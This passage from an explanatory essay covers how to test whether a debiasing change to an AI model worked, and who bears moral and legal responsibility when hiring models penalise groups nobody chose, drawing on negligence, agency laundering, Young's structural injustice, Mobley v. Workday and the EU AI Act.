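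Neufeld counts media reports as part of the perceived world, so the disagreement is partly about quantity. Suppose that 85% of the nurses someone meets or reads about are women, but only 50% of those in a model's stories. If a tenth of all the nurses this person encounters come from the model, the overall share of women is

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5%.

If half of them do, it is 67.5%. So a model could noticeably weaken the stereotype only if people got a large part of their impressions from it.

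Neufeld thinks reform may still be possible because concepts also contain beliefs about causes. People can accept that many pit bulls are aggressive but blame irresponsible owners instead of the breed, which need not contradict what they see every day. Similarly, a model can give the correct share of women among nurses and explain it by the history of the profession. Rudolph and colleagues regard this approach as a useful addition to their own proposal. It also avoids much of the bias dilemma, since the statistic stays accurate.

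The objection has less force against changing the model itself. A model learns about the world from its training data, which developers can alter directly, and its parameters stay the same until someone trains it again. If a developer changes a model so that it portrays half of nurses as men, the fact that most real nurses are women won't by itself undo the change. But the old pattern can return when the developer trains the next version on newer text from the same society, so the developer may have to repeat the correction each time. It can also return through documents that users supply, such as hospital records they want summarised, in which most of the nurses are women.

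### Checking the result

Before the change, an assessor should decide whether the aim is suppression or removal and run output tests and internal tests, then repeat the same tests afterwards. If the gap is no longer statistically significant, the change may still have failed, because a small test can miss a remaining gap. Suppose a model decides differently in 20 of 200 matched pairs, favouring each group in ten of them. The gap is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −4.4 to 4.4 percentage points. With 2,000 pairs and 100 decisions favouring each group, the interval narrows to about ±1.4 points. If the employer tolerates a gap of at most 2 points, only the larger test shows that the change worked.

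For the internal test, the assessor has to train new probes. An old probe relies on the direction that the edit removed, so it will fail even if the model still represents the category in another form. Akbari and colleagues sensibly try several flexible classifiers and report the highest accuracy any of them reaches. If the aim was only to suppress the category, a successful probe is a reason to test the outputs on more kinds of input, but it doesn't mean the change failed.

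The assessor also needs cases that played no part in making the change, such as new names, employers, languages and document formats. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on some résumés with membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured graduates of the Black colleges, and the edit reduced this gap too, although its directions came from scenarios that didn't mention colleges. Different kinds of test are just as important. Qwen3 4B, one of the models that Lan and colleagues studied, showed almost no bias when answering questions but preferred the stereotypical sentence in 57.5% of pairs.

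To detect overcorrection, the assessor should record which group each gap favours as well as its size. If a gap of 6 points in favour of white applicants becomes one of 4 points in favour of Black applicants, the gap is smaller but the model now disadvantages white applicants. The assessor should also count how often the model answers "unknown" when the text gives the answer, and check that it still uses the gender a user has stated.

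A broad test such as MMLU is too coarse to reveal the loss of a few facts. The assessor should list facts about groups that the model must keep, and ask the model about them before and after the change. For a hospital, these might include the share of women among nurses, which cancers affect only one sex, and the lower recommended dose of Ambien for women. If the edit damages such knowledge, the hospital can apply the edit only when the model assesses job applicants and leave it off for medical questions. It then has to test both versions, and again whenever the developer updates the model or someone rewrites its instructions.

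## Assigning responsibility for categories no one chose

A hospital that corrects its hiring model may still have to answer for the applicants it rejected using the earlier version. Suppose the model gave low scores to people who had left work for a few years to look after a relative, because the vendor had trained it on the records of past employees, few of whom had taken such a break. As a result, 20% of former carers got an interview, compared with 50% of other applicants. Nobody at the hospital or the vendor had listed carers as a group or decided to reject them. The carers have a serious complaint, but it isn't obvious whom they should blame.

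### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) gives two conditions that people usually have to meet before others can fairly blame them for an outcome. The first is that they caused the outcome or had enough control over it. The second is that they knew what they were doing, what it would lead to and what else they could have done.

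In the hospital's case, nobody seems to meet either condition. The clerks who kept the personnel records had nothing to do with the model. The vendor's engineers trained it but had no influence over the hospital's past hiring. The manager who bought the model could have refused it but couldn't change what it had learned. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems to control it. As for knowledge, the model's numbers are unlabelled, so even the engineers couldn't simply look up which groups it disfavoured. The result seems to be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004.

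The worry is older than current AI. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) returns to four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996, when programmers still wrote most rules by hand. These were the problem of many hands, the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable "bugs", the habit of blaming the computer, and licence terms that let companies own software without being liable for it. Many hands can make it hard to work out who did what. The other three are closer to excuses, and machine learning has made them easier to offer, since a vendor can now say that the data produced an unwanted category.

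The argument for a gap also depends on a stricter standard of control than blame normally requires. The vendor could have prevented the harm by testing the model, and the hospital by checking who was getting interviews. Neither needed to control every cause to do so. If two people each leave a gate unlocked and a child wanders onto a railway line, each is still to blame despite the other's mistake.

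*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks a ship. The captain had a duty to keep the ship safe and caused the wreck, but to be morally responsible, the captain must also have had the necessary capacities. These include being in a position to find out the relevant facts, which is less than knowing them. A captain who never looked at the chart is therefore not excused by not knowing about the rocks. If this is right, there is a responsibility gap only when nobody could have found the category with reasonable effort.

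### Negligence when a known test would have found the category

Negligence means taking less care than one should, and it requires no bad intention. Whether the vendor was negligent depends on what a competent vendor would have done. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* describes such standards of care as a baseline for judging people's conduct. In machine learning, these standards include documenting where data came from and auditing models before use.

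The vendor could have tested the hiring model simply, by taking 200 résumés and making a second version of each with a two-year caregiving break and a career start two years earlier, so that total experience stayed the same. If the second versions scored much lower, the break was the reason. Lin and Chen mention a recruiting tool, reported in 2018, that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Since then, no vendor can reasonably be surprised that a hiring model has learned a grouping nobody gave it.

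Vendors can't test for everything, though, because there is no end to the groups a model might disfavour. American negligence law has a rough rule for deciding how much care is enough, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < p × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, p the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose that the test for career breaks costs $5,000, that there is a 5% chance of its catching an unfair penalty, and that such a penalty would cost applicants $500,000 in lost earnings. Then p × L is $25,000, and skipping the test was negligent. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but the rule makes clear that p is the probability as it looked beforehand. After the harm has come to light, almost any category seems easy to have foreseen.

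Suppose instead that the model undervalued people who sing in choirs, and that most of the choir singers who applied belonged to one small church. The church's members would have been harmed just as much as the carers, but the vendor wouldn't have been negligent when it released the model, because nobody had a reason to test for choirs. This is a real gap in responsibility, but it tends to close with time, because the hospital can monitor whom it interviews and listen to complaints. Once members of the church point out that none of them ever gets an interview, the hospital has a reason to investigate and would be negligent not to.

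So negligence accounts for the carers' case fairly well, but for the choir singers' case only after someone has noticed the pattern. It also removes an incentive to stay ignorant, because vendors who could be blamed only for what they actually knew would be safest if they never tested anything.

### Agency laundering

Organisations sometimes claim that nobody is responsible when somebody plainly is. Rubel and colleagues call one way of doing this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but wants to avoid the anger of the people who teach it. The head therefore appoints a committee whose members all want to abolish the subject, then tells critics that the committee made the decision.

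On their definition, someone launders their agency if they

1. are morally responsible for some area of decisions,
2. give another person, process or system a causal role in it,
3. present that person, process or system as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable,
4. thereby obscure their own causal role, and
5. as a result fail to account properly for what happens.

The last condition distinguishes laundering from honest delegation. A head who appoints a committee out of a commitment to democracy may predict its decision just as well as a launderer would, but has only the appointment to explain and can explain it truthfully. Rubel and colleagues think laundering is wrong mainly because being responsible means being open to demands for one's reasons, and the launderer prevents others from making those demands.

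Rubel and colleagues include a case in which no employee chose the categories. In 2017, ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target people in a category called "Jew hater", which had more than 2,200 members. Because that audience was too small for an effective advertisement, Facebook's system suggested adding other categories, such as "Second Amendment". Facebook correctly explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles, but the company had decided to turn whatever users typed into products for advertisers and to sell them without checking. Rubel and colleagues regard this as a clear case of laundering.

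The hospital would be doing the same if it told rejected carers that an objective system had scored them and that there was nothing more to explain. It has a duty to hire fairly, and calling the model objective would draw attention away from its own decision to rely on the scores when hiring. It would not be laundering anything if it told the carers which model it used, what it had checked and who could review the result, even if the model had the same fault.

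But the idea can't show that anyone was to blame for the category, because its first condition already assumes that the organisation is responsible for the decisions. It identifies a second wrong, which an organisation can commit even when the original harm was an accident. In the choir singers' case, the hospital did nothing wrong by using the model, but it would be wrong to answer the complaints by blaming the software. An assessor can look for this by asking an organisation to explain a particular rejection and noting whether the answer mentions a decision a person made.

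### Responsibility without fault

The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that some injustices, which she called structural, have no culprit. In her example, a woman called Sandy becomes homeless because rents are high, landlords want a deposit, and she needs a home near her job that is suitable for her children. Her landlord and the estate agents treat her decently, and no law discriminates against her. Her situation is still unjust, because ordinary, permissible actions combine into a system that leaves people like her at risk.

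Lin and Chen argue that bias in AI is often of this kind. For example, American research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much money per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. Each grant may be defensible on its own, but together they leave more data about cystic fibrosis than about sickle cell anaemia, and developers tend to build models where data are available.

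Young proposed a second kind of responsibility to supplement blame. Everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing wrong. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on how much power they have to change the structure, how much they benefit from it, whether it harms them and so gives them an interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act.

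In the hospital's case, the model was only part of the problem. Carers have gaps in their careers partly because paid care is expensive, and employers had been choosing people without gaps long before anyone trained a model on those choices. If the vendor and the hospital had done every reasonable test and still missed the penalty, then on Young's view they would have nothing to apologise for, but they would still have to help put it right. So would other hospitals, professional bodies and the government. The vendor has the most power over the model, and the hospital benefits from quick and cheap screening. Carers have an interest in the change, so they should help too, although it seems harsh to give extra work to people who have lost out.

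If nearly everyone is responsible, as Lin and Chen say, each person can wait for the others to act. Young's four considerations help with this, but they leave people to decide for themselves what to do. Martha Nussbaum has criticised Young's claim that this responsibility does not involve blame. A hospital that knows about the penalty and does nothing for five years seems blameworthy, even if it was blameless at the start. A carer who lost a job because of the model may also want compensation from someone in particular, which a shared duty to reform society doesn't provide.

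Young's account is therefore most useful when no one was negligent, because it explains why being free of fault doesn't settle what a company should do next.

### How engineers see it

Between 2020 and 2021, researchers asked 63 employees of a large multinational technology company who is responsible for AI, deliberately leaving "responsible" undefined. Some employees didn't know. Some thought everyone involved shared the responsibility, others thought different teams were responsible for different parts, and others named one person, such as the product owner or the chief executive. Several wanted responsibility to be both shared by everyone and clearly assigned.

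The engineers encountered the problem of many hands daily. When people changed teams or left, their systems had no owner. Some engineers thought that whoever maintained a model was responsible for it, and disliked having faults sent back to them because fixing old systems was dull and brought little credit. One objected that ethics checklists made the problem worse because people who had ticked every box felt that the outcome was no longer their concern.

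The engineers in particular tended to say that the people who use a model's results are responsible for them. This view is convenient for engineers, but it is partly correct, because the same score can have very different effects depending on who uses it. Several also pointed out that others might use their tools for purposes the engineers had never intended. One proposed a chain of custody, in which each person can see who handled the system before them and passes on warnings to whoever uses it next.

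The interviews come from a single company and date from before chatbots were common. The researchers also found many participants through earlier ones, so people interested in ethics may be overrepresented. Still, the interviews suggest that the problem of many hands often results from poor record-keeping. A company can't do much about how many people work on a model, but it can record who decided what. If the vendor had recorded that its training data came from employees with unbroken careers, the hospital would have had a reason to check how the model treated people with career gaps.

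### What each role can know and change

The duties of the people involved differ because they can find out and change different things.

| Role | What they can find out | What they can change | When blame is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling data | Who is missing from the records, and why the records exist | What goes in, and what the documentation discloses | They leave out a gap they knew about |
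| Training the model | How it behaves in tests, and its internal states | The training, and whether to release the model | They skip tests that suit its intended use |
| Deploying it | How their own applicants fare | Whether and how they use the scores | They keep no records or ignore complaints |
| Auditing it | How it treats the cases they choose | What they test and what they certify | They certify more than they tested |
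| Regulating it | Patterns across many companies | Who has to test, disclose and answer | They leave a known harm with nobody answerable |

People who compile data often can't know how others will use it. Personnel records that are fine for paying pensions may be bad for predicting who will make a good nurse. The compilers' main duty is to describe the records honestly, including how they were produced. Whoever trains a model bears much more responsibility, because they choose what it predicts. The interviews with data scientists showed that they sometimes choose a target because it is easy to predict. A vendor that trained its model to predict who would stay for five years without a break would have built the penalty for carers into the target.

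The hospital can't retrain the model, but only the hospital sees its applicants. If it records career breaks, it can notice within months that hardly any former carers reach an interview. It can also decide never to reject someone for a low score alone. An auditor is in a weaker position, because the client usually decides what to audit and may keep the report private. An auditor who has compared only men with women and Black applicants with white ones should state in the report that it covers no other groups. Otherwise the hospital may reasonably assume that a clean report covers carers too.

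Regulators can close a responsibility gap in advance by deciding who will be accountable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* uses political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability is a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify what happened, and a forum, which can ask questions and impose consequences. The actor need not be the person at fault, so a law may pick whoever is best able to explain the system or pay for the damage. If the hospital has to compensate wrongly rejected applicants even when it is not at fault, it will demand more from the vendor before buying.

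Publishing a way of detecting a category changes what people in these roles can be blamed for. Suppose that on 1 March, researchers publish a cheap and reliable test for whether a model penalises career breaks. A vendor that released its model in January can't be blamed for not using the test. A vendor that releases a model in the year after publication without running it probably can, and so can an auditor who claims to have checked for unfairness towards carers but used a worse method. A vendor that runs the test, finds the penalty and sells the model anyway has gone beyond carelessness and knowingly accepted the harm.

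How a published method changes each party's responsibility depends on who can use it. A matched-pair audit needs only the model's answers, so publishing it raises the standard for both the hospital and the vendor. A probe needs the model's internal states, which a hospital that rents the model through a website can't see, so the hospital can at most ask the vendor for the results. The method also has to work before developers can be blamed for ignoring its results. Probes of users' age and gender looked very accurate until they were compared with simple word counts, and it would have been wrong to blame a developer for failing to act on those scores alone. Researchers who publish a method can help by stating what it misses, how often it raises a false alarm and what it costs to run, because others will judge developers by it.

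### Liability without intent in the United States

American law has long held employers liable for some harms they never intended. The Supreme Court first recognised this liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination, in 1991. A neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it has a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is a business necessity, according to Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire*.

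This suits learned categories well, because nobody has to prove what anyone knew. But the law protects only certain groups, and carers as such aren't one of them. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the hospital, and that 20% of the women and 5% of the men have taken a break to care for someone. With interview rates of 20% for carers and 50% for everyone else, the rate for women is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 50% = 44%,

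and the rate for men is 48.5%. A penalty of 30 points for carers has shrunk to a difference of 4.5 points between women and men. The 95% interval for that difference is about 0.1 to 8.9 points, so it is only just statistically significant, and with half as many applicants it wouldn't be. Men who have cared for a relative would have no claim based on sex at all, although the model treats them just as badly.

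Since 2025, the federal government has also tried to end disparate-impact liability. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), on 23 April 2025. It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing all laws that include such liability, including the employment provisions of Title VII. It also revoked the presidential approval of parts of the Justice Department's rules for federally funded programmes, ordered a review of pending investigations and lawsuits, and directed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides similar state laws.

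According to the order, disparate-impact liability pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid being sued, and people should be treated as individuals. The business necessity defence partly addresses the concern about balancing, since an employer with a good reason for a test may keep it however unequal the results. The carers could well agree that people should be treated as individuals, because the model marked them down for a pattern in other people's careers. But without liability for effects, they would have to prove an intent to discriminate that nobody had.

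An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so applicants and their lawyers can still sue. But they can't expect much help from federal agencies, which matters to people who have no access to the model and little money for experts. States can go further on their own. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 forbids employers to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, which comes close to banning agency laundering in court.

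### The Workday case

The leading lawsuit about AI in hiring tests whether a software vendor is liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has depression and anxiety, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. He was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

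In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let most of the case continue. Federal law applies to employers and their agents, and she ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Not every software company qualifies. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision.

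The judge also described a legal version of the responsibility gap. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. Treating the vendor as an agent closes this gap by making the vendor liable.

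But she dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, but under binding precedent, being aware of a harmful effect isn't the same as intending it. If a vendor finds an unwanted category in its model and keeps selling the model, most people would blame the vendor much more than before, but the finding alone may make no difference to a claim of intentional discrimination.

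*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had objected that the applicants differed in their qualifications and had applied to different employers. Judge Lin replied that they shared the important question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages people over 40. A single model used by many employers may therefore be easier to challenge than many separate managers, because evidence about how it works applies to everyone it scored.

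More than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday is headquartered there (Hoff, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, 2026). By September, the plaintiffs were asking to represent much larger classes of applicants (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims. A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

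Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest arguments, which rely heavily on the involvement of many parties. Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the decisions. It points out that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

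Workday notes that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it. Without records of applicants' ages, nobody can show whether a model treats older people fairly. Workday also notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. If older applicants did equally badly with both groups, the cause would probably be something other than the AI, but these reports don't show that both groups rejected people equally often.

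A matched-pair audit could provide more direct evidence. Mobley's application gave 1995 as the year of his degree. A tester with access to the software could change this to 2015, keep the listed skills and experience the same, and see whether the score rises. That would show how this sign of age affects the score, but not how much weight each employer gave to the score.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union relies more on duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes most software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. Under Article 10, developers of such systems must examine the training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, under strict safeguards, if no other data would do. Article 26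 requires employers that use the system to monitor it and assign a competent person to oversee it.

These duties come close to a legal standard of care. A vendor that never examined its training data couldn't excuse itself by saying that nobody had chosen the category. It is less certain whether the vendor would have had to look for a penalty on carers. Article 10 is about discrimination that EU law already prohibits, so the carers would again have to rely mainly on the fact that most of them are women.

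Under the original Act, these duties would apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A company or assessor relying on Article 10 therefore has to check the date in the current text.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited biometric categorisation systems that use data such as images of people's faces to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data sets and for some police work. It doesn't cover inferring sex or age, and it doesn't apply to a model that guesses someone's race from the text of a résumé, because that text is not biometric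 data.

### Categories found only in internal states

In the United States, a category that exists only in a model's internal states is very unlikely to be unlawful. A disparate impact claim requires a significant disadvantage to a protected group, caused by a specific practice. The mortgage model with different internal states for Black and white names approved both groups at almost the same rate, so an applicant could not show a significant disadvantage. A claim of intentional discrimination would also fail, because the intent must belong to a person or company, not to a direction in a model's internal states.

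The EU's rules probably don't cover such a category directly either. Article 10 of the AI Act concerns data sets, which a developer can examine without looking inside the model. The ban on biometric categorisation depends on a system's purpose, since the Act defines these systems as ones meant to assign people to categories. The ban would probably not cover a model that checks passport photographs and happens to encode race, but it would cover one that its owner uses to sort customers by race.

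Internal evidence can still matter once there is a disparity in outcomes. If a hiring model advances fewer Black applicants, and deleting a racial direction at its natural size removes the difference, the plaintiffs have good evidence of what caused it. The vendor might use the same method to show that something else caused the difference. Both uses require the model's parameters, which applicants can usually get only through a court order.

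A developer that finds a category in its model's internal states may have no legal duty to remove it, but the finding is a reason to test the model's decisions more widely. If it doesn't run those tests and the category later turns out to affect decisions, the developer can no longer say that nobody could have known.
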